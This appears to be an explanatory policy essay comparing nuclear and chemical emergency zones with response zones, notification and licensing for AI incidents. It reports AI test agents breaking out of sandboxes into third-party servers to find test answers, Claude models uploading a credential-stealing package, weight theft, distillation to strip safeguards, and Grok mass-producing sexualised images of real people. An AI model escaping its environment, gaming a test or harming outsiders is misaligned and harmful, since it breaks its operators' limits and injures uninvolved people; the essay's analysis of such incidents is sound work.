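# Setting response zones, notification duties and licence conditions for AI incidents that are not tied to a place

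## What an emergency boundary decides, and which AI incidents have no natural one

Emergency planning for a dangerous site usually begins with a boundary. An authority estimates how far the harm from an accident could travel, draws a line at about that distance, and plans for the people who live inside it. Nuclear plants and large chemical works have had such boundaries for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now cause emergencies too, including break-ins at companies that had no part in building or testing the system, and many of these emergencies have no site to measure from. Planners still have to make the decisions that a boundary would otherwise determine.

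At a nuclear plant, the emergency boundary determines where to prepare protective action, whom to warn, and whether the plant may run. In the United States, one regulation covers all three, and its current text is in *§ 50.47 Emergency plans* on eCFR, the online edition of the federal code. Each plant has two emergency planning zones (EPZs), where officials prepare protective actions in advance. The inner zone generally extends about 10 miles from the reactor and addresses the airborne plume, while the outer zone generally extends about 50 miles and addresses contaminated food. Planners derive these distances from estimates of how far a harmful dose could travel. For the inner zone, officials must consider evacuation and sheltering, with potassium iodide as a supplement, and the plant's owner must keep estimates of how long an evacuation would take.

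The same boundary determines which members of the public must be warned. The operator must have procedures for alerting state and local response organisations, and the plans must include a way to give everyone in the 10-mile zone early warning and clear instructions.

Permission to operate also depends on emergency planning for the zone, so a bad evacuation plan can keep a sound reactor switched off. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues no initial operating licence until it finds reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. As written in 1980, the rule also covered reactors that were already running. If serious planning deficiencies remained four months after the NRC identified them, it would decide quickly whether to shut the reactor down or take some other step.

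Chemical works follow a similar pattern under different names. In Britain the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, sets a "consultation distance" around each major hazard site to manage population growth nearby, according to its guidance on land-use planning. The local council writes and tests the emergency plan for the area outside the site. According to Cheshire East Council's page *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH)*, everyone in the "Public Information Zone" around a site gets a safety letter every five years. European Union law also lets a regulator stop a works from opening or continuing to operate.

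Each of these decisions has a counterpart in AI. A *response zone* is the set of people, places, systems or model copies for which someone plans or takes protective action in an incident. A *notification boundary* is the rule for who must tell whom about an incident, and by when. A *licensing decision* is an authority's decision to allow, attach conditions to, suspend or restore an activity. In AI, that activity may be training a model, using it inside the company, offering it to customers or publishing it.

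One line on a map can decide all of this at a nuclear power station because the cause, the harm and the witnesses are close together. A release starts at the reactor and reaches the people living nearby first. The operator has the instruments, and American state and local plans base the minimum first response on the operator's information. If the cause, the harm or the witnesses were somewhere else, a single line would no longer work.

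### Weights, access and agents

An AI model is a program that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on publishing such models, defines a model's *weights* as the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. For an emergency planner, the important fact is that weights are files, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

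With *API (application programming interface) access*, a model's weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over a network. The provider can log each account's requests and close the account. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. Users can then run and modify it without restriction, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) points out, and the developer cannot recall it. The paper estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If that gap holds, a capability that a provider can switch off today will probably be available in an open-weight model within about a year.

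An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps toward a goal, such as creating files, using websites or handing tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set.

### Four kinds of incident

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides AI incidents into attacks on an AI system and harm from a system's misuse or malfunction. That division suits an agency deciding which of its guidance to rewrite. For drawing a boundary, it is more useful to sort incidents by where the cause lies, where the harm falls and who can see it.

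Model weights may be stolen or leaked in one place, but whoever holds the copies chooses where the harm falls. In an invented case, a contractor in Dublin copies a model's weights onto a drive in March and sells them. By summer, one copy is running in a rented data centre in São Paulo and another is circulating on a file-sharing network. The developer may find the theft in its own logs, but it can't see what happens afterwards because it receives no records from a model running on somebody else's machines. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a scenario in which a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful system. They warned that such a loss could significantly undermine a government's ability to respond, and recommended that the government ensure protections are in place before anyone builds sufficiently capable systems. Deliberate publication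 creates much the same problem, even though the date is public and nobody has broken the law. Bengio and colleagues describe the spread of risk after release as irreversible, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

Misuse through an API looks easier to respond to, because the provider holds the weights and the logs and can switch the model off. But the account holder who causes the incident may be in one country while the model runs in a second and the victim is in a third. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported that attackers used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. The provider's request logs may not reveal whether an attack worked, and the victim sees an intrusion but cannot easily tell which model, if any, was behind it. Raunak and Cihon's scenarios include a state actor that spreads its operation over several accounts with one provider.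 An attacker who used several providers would be even harder to spot.

API misuse can also lead to copying. In another of their scenarios, an attacker trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, a technique called distillation, to build a version without the original's restraints. Closing the attacker's account at that point has no effect on the new model.

The best-documented kind of incident is one in which an agent acts on a third party's system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their sealed environment and into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. The cause was in OpenAI's research network, but the harm was to a company that was not taking part. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026), and Axios'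 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs among the outsiders they reached. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a licensing rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to it.

Each company saw a different part of the incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, announced it and reported it to law enforcement before it knew whose agent was responsible (Gold, 2026, *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*, CNN). OpenAI's security team separately noticed odd activity inside its own network. An OpenAI monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, weeks before the breach, and the on-call staff decided that the test could continue.

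Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, with the earliest incidents dating from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The evidence was in transcripts that nobody had read closely enough. Anthropic regards these cases as nearer to an operational failure than to a misaligned model, because the test prompt told Claude that it had no internet access when a misconfiguration had left the connection open. That distinction matters for preventing another incident, but the affected organisations needed to be told either way.

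*Distributed harm*, the remaining kind, consists of many small injuries across a large population, none of which would count as an emergency alone. Suppose an update makes a chatbot with 300 million users agree slightly too readily with people who doubt their prescriptions, and one user in 100,000 stops taking a medicine they need. A single change at the provider has then harmed 3,000 people in separate homes, but each of their doctors sees only one of them, so nobody involved sees an emergency.

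*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that even providers and deployers may fail to detect incidents with diffuse effects, so that detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected. It cites an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. The operators of those services had their own operating data to examine, so monitors would probably do worse at detecting a slow change in how patients behave. The paper also leaves open how to count such a case. The 3,000 patients could be one incident or 3,000, and if a reporting threshold is applied to each injury separately, they might never meet it.

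### Not tied to a place, but not worldwide either

An AI incident that is not tied to a place can still be limited to a few victims. Bengio and colleagues write that misuse and malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere in the world. That is true of where harm could occur, but a responder needs to know where it has occurred. If an agent breaks into a hospital supplier in Lyon, a bank in Nairobi and a university in Osaka, and affects nobody else, the response zone is those three organisations. Any circle on a map that contained all three would also contain a few billion people the incident had not affected.

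One of the Anthropic incidents shows the gap between exposure and effect. Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anyone in the world could have downloaded the package during the hour or so it was up, and it ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them. Claude did not know the company existed, but its code took the company's credentials. A planner who sized the response by exposure would have tried to warn every Python user, when the people who needed help were the owners of those 15 systems. Anthropic has not published where any of the systems were, but their owners can be contacted without knowing that.

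OpenAI's wider review has produced a longer list. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, by late September 2026 the company had notified more than 100 organisations its models may have affected in some way, and it expected to notify more. A 10-mile radius is known on the day the plant opens, whereas a list of affected parties starts out incomplete and may stay that way. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, the former US defence official Gregory Allen points out that Anthropic found its break-ins because it went looking, and that nobody knows how widespread autonomous AI hacking is. A list may therefore be short because the incident was small or because few people have checked.

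Some AI incidents are worldwide. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, people in any country could run it. Other distributed harm may be limited to one group. The hypothetical chatbot update might affect patients on every continent, or only those who write to it in Portuguese. A planner therefore has to ask separately whether an incident has a location and how many people it affects.

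### Physical harm still happens somewhere

A digital cause can have effects as local as those of any chemical leak. *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (2023), a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), has an exercise in which a resident of the fictional Central City rings the water plant because the kitchen tap smells of bleach. An inspector tests the water by hand and finds far too much chlorine, although the control system shows normal readings. The plant's technicians suspect tampering but cannot yet confirm it. The water department issues a "Do Not Drink" notice anyway, and the emergency manager opens the operations centre, works out which jurisdictions are affected and helps get drinking water to people.

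In another exercise, a dismissed billing specialist uses a fake account to get back into a city power company's computers and alters about 50,000 records. Thousands of homes and businesses lose electricity, and somebody has to find the residents who depend on powered medical equipment.

Neither story involves AI, but the local tasks would be the same if the culprit were an AI agent. *Containment* means stopping an incident from spreading, for example by halting a model or isolating a system, and it is work for specialists who may be far away. FEMA does not expect emergency managers to do it. They deal with the consequences, and may be well into that work before anyone realises that the cause was digital. The water notice has to go out to Central City whether the cause is a faulty valve, a former employee or an agent running on another continent.

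## How planners turn a physical hazard into a distance

When something harmful spreads from one place through air or water, planners can estimate how far away it stays dangerous. They choose the accidents to plan for, estimate what each would release, and model how the release thins as it travels. Then they pick a dose or concentration that justifies protective action, and set the boundary where the modelled exposure falls to that level. The calculation is short, but most of its inputs are judgements, and changing one can change the radius considerably.

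### From an accident to a line

The distance depends heavily on which accidents the planner considers. Planning only for small leaks would require no zone, while planning for the largest imaginable release in the worst conditions would require a zone covering several states. In the 1970s the NRC and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the problem to a joint task force, which published its report, NUREG-0396, in 1978. The task force considered basing zones on risk or cost-effectiveness, according to the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023). It decided to base them on the consequences of a range of accidents, including severe ones. Its figures came from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early attempt to calculate how often a reactor core might melt and what would then escape.

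Working from consequences still involves probability, because somebody has to decide which accidents are too unlikely to include. The NRC's 2020 draft of its rule for small reactors referred to a "spectrum of credible accidents". Commenters asked what that meant, and the final rule dropped the phrase. Applicants must now consider how likely an accident is, along with its size, its timing and the weather. One tool for this is probabilistic risk assessment, which traces chains of equipment failures and estimates the chance of each. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that this method is central to emergency planning under Part 53, a voluntary licensing route that the NRC approved in March 2026.

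The next input is the release, or "source term", which describes how much of each radioactive material gets out, in what form, and when. The timing affects the plan as much as the quantity does. The Reactor Safety Study assumed that a major release could begin anywhere from less than an hour to several hours after an accident started. Officials can look at the readings before deciding what to do if they have most of a day, but with less than an hour they have to follow decisions they made years earlier.

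The released material forms a plume, which spreads out as it drifts. For a steady release at ground level, a standard approximation for the concentration along the plume's centre line is:

concentration = Q / (π × u × σy × σz)

Q is the rate of release, u is the wind speed, and σy and σz measure the plume's width and height at a given distance. If the width grows in proportion to distance and the height grows with the square root of distance, the concentration falls as distance to the power 1.5, so air four times as far away has an eighth of the contamination. On a still, clear night the plume stays shallow and dilutes more slowly. The formula assumes steady weather over even ground, but rain can wash much of a real plume onto one village.

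Planners then need a level of exposure at which to act. American planners measure dose in rem, a unit that accounts for the biological harm done by different kinds of radiation. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, including medical scans. The EPA's guides recommend evacuation or sheltering when people would otherwise receive 1 to 5 rem over four days. A dose of that size doesn't cause immediate illness, and the guides are meant to limit the risk of cancer later.

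Radiation kills quickly only at much higher doses, and the risk drops steeply as the dose falls. *Fukushima and Emergency Planning* (2014) takes figures from the Reactor Safety Study for people who receive minimal medical treatment. In those figures, halving the whole-body dose from 400 rads to 200 (a rad here is about the same as a rem) cuts the chance of death within 60 days by a factor of about 250, to roughly 0.3%. If dose falls as distance to the power 1.5, somebody 1.6 miles away gets half the dose of somebody 1 mile away. A fairly short radius can therefore take in most of the people in immediate danger. Regulators generally assume that cancer risk, by contrast, declines in proportion to dose, so a line drawn to limit cancer marks a level of risk that somebody decided to accept.

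### A radius from invented numbers

Suppose an accident would give 30 rem over four days to a person 1 mile downwind, and the dose falls as distance to the power 1.5. At a distance of r miles, the dose is 30 / r^1.5 rem. Setting that equal to a threshold T and solving for the distance gives:

r = (30 / T)^(2/3)

With a threshold of 1 rem, the radius is about 9.7 miles. The inputs are invented and were chosen to give a result near the American distance of 10 miles. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

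| Input changed | Radius in miles |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7 |
| Release twice as large | 15.3 |
| Release a tenth as large | 2.1 |
| Release a hundredth as large | 0.4 |
| Threshold of 0.5 rem | 15.3 |
| Threshold of 5 rem | 3.3 |
| Dose falls as distance to the power 2 | 5.5 |
| Dose falls as distance to the power 1.2 | 17.0 |

Doubling the release has the same effect as halving the threshold, because the distance depends only on their ratio. Either change lengthens the radius by 59% and makes the circle's area two and a half times as large. If people live evenly across the area, planners have two and a half times as many to warn and move. Within the EPA's range of 1 to 5 rem, a threshold of 1 rem gives a 9.7-mile circle and a threshold of 5 rem gives a 3.3-mile one, and the larger circle has more than eight times the area.

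Uncertainty in the model can affect the calculated distance as much as the choice of threshold does. The NRC acknowledges in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, that for doses below 25 rem the calculated distance can vary by kilometres. For a zone less than 2 miles in radius, that variation could be as large as the radius.

### Why 10 miles, and why 50

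The NUREG-0396 task force checked its 10-mile distance against several kinds of accident. Doses beyond 10 miles would stay below the level for protective action in the accidents that designers had to guard against, and in most accidents in which the core melted. In the worst core melts, doses beyond 10 miles could exceed that level but would generally not be immediately life-threatening. The task force also judged that detailed planning within 10 miles would give officials a substantial base for expanding the response if they had to.

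Harm could therefore extend beyond the 10-mile line. The task force estimated that a core melt would have about a 30% chance of giving people at 10 miles a dose above the lower action level. It argued that few people beyond the line would need to move before there was time to decide what to do.

For the 50-mile food zone, the main concern was milk from cows that graze on contaminated grass. The task force reasoned that much of the particulate matter would have settled by that distance, and that shifting winds would generally keep contamination beyond it below the action levels. It also thought that some of the iodine would change into forms that do not readily enter food. Finally, it matched the two zones so that contamination was about as likely to exceed the food limits at 50 miles as the plume limits at 10 miles.

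Local planners can adjust the circle to follow roads, hills and county lines, and they would not normally evacuate all of it. Under American guidance, they generally start with everyone within 2 miles of the reactor and people up to 5 miles downwind, an area shaped like a keyhole on a map.

### Zones that grow and shrink with the hazard

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends several zones around a nuclear reactor, each for different protective actions. In the innermost, the precautionary action zone, people act on conditions inside the plant, before any significant release. Its recommended radius is 3 to 5 km for reactors that produce more than 1,000 megawatts of heat, and 0.5 to 3 km for those that produce between 100 and 1,000. For large reactors, IAEA guidance adds a zone of 15 to 30 km in which officials prepare urgent measures such as sheltering and evacuation. It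 also suggests distances of about 100 km for monitoring and possible later relocation, and about 300 km for controls on food and goods. A dairy farmer 200 km away, for example, may need to be told quickly to bring the cows indoors, but doesn't need an evacuation route.

The United States has also allowed smaller zones for smaller reactors. The NRC approved 5-mile zones for three of them: Fort St. Vrain, Big Rock Point and La Crosse. Its 2023 rule turned such exceptions into a general method, which small and novel reactors may use in place of the fixed distances. Under that rule, in section 50.160 and a companion section of the federal code, the plume zone is the area that meets two conditions: the projected dose exceeds 1 rem over 96 hours, and "predetermined, prompt" protective measures are needed. An area that meets the first condition may not meet the second if a release would begin only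 after many hours, because officials may then have time to decide what to do.

An operator has more duties if the resulting line falls outside the plant's fence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors*, these include agreements with outside agencies, a deadline for notifying them, an evacuation time estimate, public alerts and joint exercises. The NRC must also judge the outside plans, with advice from FEMA. An operator whose zone ends at the fence avoids these requirements but must still be able to classify an accident, notify responders and recommend protective action. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to want a short radius, especially after local refusal to plan an evacuation helped keep the finished Shoreham plant in New York from ever opening commercially.

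NuScale, an American reactor company, won approval in 2022 for a method of calculating the zone around its small reactor. World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning* reports that the zone at a plant proposed for a group of western utilities could have stopped at the site boundary. The project was cancelled the next year, so the smaller zone was never tested there. Utility Dive reports that when the NRC first sought comment on its small-reactor rule, critics, including some regulators, worried that shrinking the zone could be dangerous.

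The NRC now wants to extend the approach to large reactors. In May 2025 the president ordered it to revise its rules wholesale, and on July 1, 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a package of changes. The plume zone would generally extend about 2 to 10 miles. Reactors producing less than 300 megawatts of heat would be allowed a zone that ends at the site boundary, and the operator of any reactor could request a case-by-case calculation or use the performance-based rules of section 50.160. The package would drop the 50-mile food zone and instead require plans to describe how officials would keep contaminated food and water away from people.

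The case for the change rests partly on newer accident studies, which the NRC says show how conservative the 1978 analysis was for both large and small reactors. It argues that exposure through food would build up over weeks or months, leaving time to find the contamination with drones and digital mapping. It also says that 1 rem was never a dose limit. If no plausible accident exceeds that dose outside the plant, the operator can show that the plant needs no zone. If some do, planners are supposed to weigh likelihood, timing and the usefulness of acting at once, and need not extend the zone until the dose beyond it is below 1 rem in every accident.

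That is a coherent reading of the method, but it leaves more to the analyst. Under the old rule, two engineers who disagreed about the source term still got the same 10-mile distance. The NRC cites the IAEA's innermost ring as support for its lower bound, and 2 miles does fall within that ring's range of 3 to 5 km. But the IAEA also recommends a much wider second ring, where officials prepare measures they may need to take within hours.

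None of this could take effect while the NRC was still taking comments, which were due by August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Until then, the 10-mile and 50-mile zones remained the general rule for large American reactors. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency has finished a different rule, about reusing military and government test data, which it described as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order.

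### Chemicals, floods and borders

Chemical planners make much the same calculation but assume a worse accident. Under the EPA's Risk Management Program, a site that holds enough of a listed substance has to model a worst-case release. The owner picks the vessel or pipe whose release would travel furthest and assumes that it loses all its contents. For a toxic gas, the owner assumes that everything escapes within ten minutes, normally into a light wind of 1.5 metres a second and very stable air. The owner may count passive protection, such as a wall around the tank, but not a sprinkler or a shut-off valve, which might fail.

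The result is a "distance to endpoint". For a toxic substance, the endpoint is a concentration that the EPA sets. Chlorine's is 0.0087 milligrams per litre of air, or about 3 parts per million. For an explosion, it is a pressure wave of 1 pound per square inch, which can break windows and damage houses. The owner draws a circle with the distance to endpoint as its radius, estimates how many people live inside it, and notes any schools and hospitals. A site can qualify for the program's lightest duties if it has a clean five-year record and no homes or public places lie within the worst-case distance.

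A gas cloud drifts one way, so in any single accident it would miss most people in the circle. The circle is still useful because nobody knows the wind direction in advance. The owner must also model a more likely accident, this time counting the effect of the valves and sprinklers, and fire services usually find that model more useful.

Water from a failed dam follows the valley, so a circle around the dam would be useless. Engineers instead assume that the dam fails, often once on a dry day and once during a great flood, and calculate where the water would go. The resulting inundation map shows how deep the water would get and when it would arrive. It may include a town 50 km downstream but leave out a house on a hill 300 metres from the dam.

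The arrival time determines what kind of warning can work. If the front of the flood travels at 10 miles an hour, a village 2 miles below the dam has 12 minutes and a town 40 miles below it has four hours. The town can wait for the police to close roads and knock on doors, but the village needs a siren that the dam's own staff can sound. France's largest dams have a "quarter-hour zone" around them, which the flood would reach within about 15 minutes. The operator must alert people there directly because the authorities would be too slow.

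Distance can also decide whether a government has to tell its neighbours about a hazardous site. A 1992 United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) convention on industrial accidents requires countries to identify activities that could cause harm across a border and notify the countries at risk. (Nuclear accidents have a separate notification convention.) Under the UNECE convention's location criteria, a site with enough of a dangerous substance qualifies if it lies within 15 km of the border and an accident could send fire, blast or toxic gas across it. For substances that could poison water, the test is instead whether the site is in the catchment of a river or lake that the countries share.

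A spill in January 2000 shows why 15 km would be too short a distance for rivers. A dam at a gold-processing works near Baia Mare in Romania gave way and released about 100,000 cubic metres of water containing cyanide. The cyanide flowed into Hungary, killed fish along the Tisza, and went on through Yugoslavia into the Danube. It was still measurable at the Danube delta, some 2,000 km downstream.

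### What happened outside the circles

After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet authorities cleared an area that eventually reached 30 km from the reactor, moving about 116,000 people that year. There was also heavy contamination in patches around Gomel and Mogilev in Belarus and Bryansk in Russia, in places about 200 km away, where rain had fallen as the plume passed. The authorities later relocated roughly 220,000 more people. Many children far outside the evacuated area drank milk containing radioactive iodine, and thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms and lifted the last controls in 2012.

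American planners could fairly answer that Chernobyl's reactor was a different type from those their zones were designed for. It had no Western-style containment building, and its fire carried radioactive material high into the air for about ten days. Fukushima was harder to dismiss because the three reactors that melted down there were of an American design and had containment structures.

Japan had planned for a zone of 8 to 10 km. On the evening of March 11, 2011, the government ordered people within 3 km of the plant to leave. It extended the order to 10 km early the next morning and to 20 km that evening, and on March 15 it told everyone between 20 and 30 km to stay indoors. Wind carried contamination north-west, and rain and snow brought it down over the village of Iitate, most of which lay outside even the 30 km line. The government did not tell Iitate to evacuate until April. It acted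 because residents might receive 20 millisieverts (2 rem) over a year. This is a different test from 1 rem in four days, because ground that poses little danger over a few days may still be unsafe to live on for a long time.

On March 16 the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 50 miles (80 km) from the plant, four times the radius of Japan's evacuation zone. NRC staff had little information from the site, and their computer runs assumed severe damage to reactor cores and stored fuel. On the invented curve above, an eightfold increase in the release quadruples the radius. Estimates of the release can easily differ by that much in the first week of a confused accident.

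Evacuation was dangerous too, so the wider circle was not necessarily the safer one. At Futaba Hospital, about 4.5 km from the plant, and a nearby home for the elderly, dozens of patients died during or soon after the evacuation. Some had spent hours on buses without medical care. Nomura and colleagues (2013) studied five nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma and found that the death rate after the evacuation was about 2.7 times the rate before it. Results differed a great deal between homes, which suggests that the way staff moved and received frail people mattered as well as the decision to move them. Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the disaster's indirect effects, such as exhaustion and interrupted treatment, though evacuation did not cause all of them.

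By contrast, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no documented health effects among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation from the accident. That comparison needs care, since doses stayed low partly because people left and partly because the wind blew much of the release out to sea. Even so, the way the hospital was emptied is hard to defend, because many of the patients would probably have been safer staying indoors for a few more hours with staff and medicine.

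Thomas McKenna asked the NRC to build that lesson into its rules. According to a letter from the NRC, his petition sought protective actions that would probably do more good than harm, counting the physical effects of moving people as well as those of radiation. In July 2025 the agency agreed to consider the issue in its rulemaking (NRC, 2025). The 2026 proposal uses a similar argument to justify smaller zones, saying that an automatic response "could do more harm than benefit" where the concern is long-term cancer risk.

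Planners argue that a small zone can still protect people outside it, because the zone only marks where action is automatic and officials can extend the response beyond it. NUREG-0396 gave this as one of its reasons for stopping at 10 miles. The NRC repeated the argument in 2026 and added that officials could define a response area during the emergency. Under the proposal, plans would have to describe suitable action both inside and outside the zone. Japan extended its response this way when it expanded its evacuation orders from 3 km to 20 km in less than a day.

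A command centre, a trained radiation team and a working telephone list can serve a larger area at short notice, but bus contracts and beds for patients on ventilators must already be in place. Futaba Hospital was well inside the planned zone and still had no workable way to evacuate, so a larger zone alone would not have helped its patients. Japan nevertheless widened its zones to 5 km for precautionary action and about 30 km for urgent measures, in line with the IAEA's rings. The United States is proposing to shrink its zones.

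Whether that is wise depends largely on how much officials would know in the first hours. Drawing the area during the emergency requires readings from the ground. In March 2011, the earthquake, tsunami and power cuts left 23 of Fukushima Prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors unusable.

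## Why distance fails for digital incidents, and what remains of it

Fukushima Prefecture lost most of its radiation monitors, but distance was still a useful guide for its officials. The reactors did not move, the contamination generally thinned as it travelled, and people further away usually had longer to leave. A radius works when harm comes from one source, weakens with distance and takes time to arrive, and when the release eventually ends. Planners must also know who is exposed, and responders near the harm must have the means to act.

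These conditions hold only roughly even for a reactor, since rain left more contamination in Iitate than in some villages closer to the plant. Some AI incidents violate them far more than others.

| Assumption | Copied weights | Misuse through an API | Agent on others' systems | Distributed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm weakens with distance | No | No | No | No |
| There is one source | Only until somebody makes a copy | Usually one provider | Usually one operator | Often one provider |
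| The release ends | No | Yes, when the provider cuts access | Yes, when the operator halts the agent | Only if the provider finds and reverses the cause |
| Arrival takes time | Minutes to copy, longer to use | Anything from seconds to months | Often only minutes | Weeks or months |
| The exposed population is known | No | Partly | Partly, from logs | Users yes, injured people no |
| Responders near the harm can act | On the effects only | On their own systems only | On their own systems only | One patient at a time |

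Distance is a poor basis for setting response zones for digital incidents because sending a request across an ocean is about as easy as sending it across a street. A stolen model works as well in São Paulo as in Dublin. Widely spread harm can still be uneven, but it tends to vary with language, age or illness rather than distance.

Misuse through an API comes closest to the old pattern, because one company runs the model and can switch it off. Copied weights are furthest from it, because nobody can recall them after release, as *Beyond the Binary* points out. So far, most documented criminal use has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

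The record would probably lean toward misuse of hosted services in any case, because providers publish reports about misuse of their own services but nobody collects logs from a model on a private machine. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar point about what developers can observe, and cites University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models running locally could power a self-spreading computer worm. No single provider could switch off such malware.

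Distributed harm may continue indefinitely. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Psychological harm among a chatbot's users worldwide constantly met the rule for harm that crosses borders. Escalating every time would make the rule meaningless, but never escalating would hide a serious harm. A boundary on a map would have the same problem, because it would always include every country.

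Digital incidents also separate knowledge of what is happening from the power to stop it. When a tank leaks chlorine, a fire crew can see where the gas is coming from and may be able to close the valve. When an AI agent breaks into a bank in Nairobi, the bank's staff can disconnect their servers but can't halt the agent. Its operator can, but may not know which servers it reached. Gomez and colleagues treat this split as one reason to escalate some incidents before anyone has confirmed harm.

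### How long a copy takes

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. A plume in a wind of 5 metres a second takes about 54 minutes to travel the 10 miles to the edge of an American planning zone, which is enough time for a thief to make four copies of the model, one after another.

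The plume takes longer to reach places farther away, and nearly two hours to reach a town 20 miles away. The time needed to copy a file depends on its size and the slowest part of the connection, and hardly at all on where the recipient is. A one-terabyte file takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes to copy at 1 gigabit a second, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. If a developer capped outgoing traffic from the machines that hold its weights at 10 megabits a second, copying that file would take more than nine days, which might give somebody time to notice the theft. Anthropic announced limits of this general kind in 2025.

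Nobody has been hurt by the end of the 13 minutes. To run the model without compression, the thief still needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But the developer can no longer keep the model in one place.

A plume also gets weaker as it spreads. In the earlier example, air four times as far from the reactor held an eighth of the contamination. A copy of a model is identical to the original and, in the same hands, just as dangerous. If police trace and wipe 99 copies out of 100, the remaining holder still has the whole model. If that person and every later holder each pass on a copy every 13 minutes, there will be more than 100 copies again in about an hour and a half.

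The number of copies still matters, because each new holder is another person who might do harm. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The overall risk is then 1% with one holder, about 63% with 100, and close to certainty with 1,000. The 1% is invented, but whatever the figure, an extra holder adds most to the risk when there are few others.

### Blocking by country

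The nearest digital equivalent of a radius is a national border. A company or an internet provider can estimate a user's country from their network address and block users in chosen countries. This method was tested publicly on a large scale in early 2026. The conditions should have favoured it, because one company ran the model and could change or withdraw it at any time.

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with an account on Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Requests rose sharply after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and January 8, compared with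 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimate that at least 1.8 million of these 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

That is an average of more than 8,000 an hour. Gomez and colleagues cite a lower figure, about 6,700 an hour at the peak, so the two counts must have used different definitions or methods. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, sampled 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group did not look at the prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures made from text alone. The group also used an AI tool to sort the images. Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual material, held 43,000 videos at its peak, and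 Grok was making that many sexualised pictures every five or six hours.

X restricted image generation on its platform to paying users on January 8. Indonesia blocked Grok two days later and Malaysia the day after that, the first countries to do so (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines announced a ban on January 15. By then X had said that Grok's account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user. It had also promised to "geoblock" the generation of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*), but did not specify the jurisdictions.

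There is a little evidence that the national blocks cut off access. An AFP reporter in Kuala Lumpur sent Grok prompts on the day of Malaysia's block and got no response. But that was one reporter on one day, and users can often get round a national block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Timing was a bigger problem. Indonesia acted two days after the end of the period Conger and colleagues studied, so no national block could have prevented any of those 4.4 million images.

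A national block also depends on where the user is, although the person who needs protection is the one in the photograph. A block in Malaysia stops users there, but somebody in Leeds could still upload a picture of a woman in Kuala Lumpur.

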